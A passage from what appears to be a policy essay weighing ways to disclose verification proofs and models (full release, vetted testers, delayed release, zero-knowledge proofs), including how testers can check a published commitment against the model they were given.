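|---|---|---|
| Full release | The proof, the assumptions and, if they have the product, whether it matches the model | Everything in the files, which they can search privately for as long as they like |
| Release to vetted testers | Only the verdict that the testers or the developer publish | Little, unless somebody leaks the files |
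| Delayed release | Nothing during the delay, then the same as with a full release | The same as with a full release, but later and preferably after repairs |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the hidden model has the public property | The property, the certificate and whatever follows from them |

Vetted testers suit a system with few owners and a flaw that would be expensive to repair in public view. HACMS is the best example. However, a company that hires its own evaluators may get the half-hearted ones Anderson describes. Vetting also works less well as more people need access. Swire concluded that security clearances are generally unsuitable for protecting information about civilian computer security.

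Delaying publication helps only if someone uses the time. Developers can use current AI tools to search for flaws, fix what they find and give customers time to install the fixes. The vendor that argued for nine months gained nothing from the notice, and neither did its customers. If nobody can repair a product, a delay only postpones the problem unless customers use the time to replace it.

Developers can also combine these forms. They could publish a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof, and give vetted testers the full model and the random number. The testers could recalculate the commitment to confirm that the developer gave them the same model the public proof refers to. They could then compare that model with the product and judge the hidden assumptions. The public would still have to trust the testers on both points, but could check the proof for itself.
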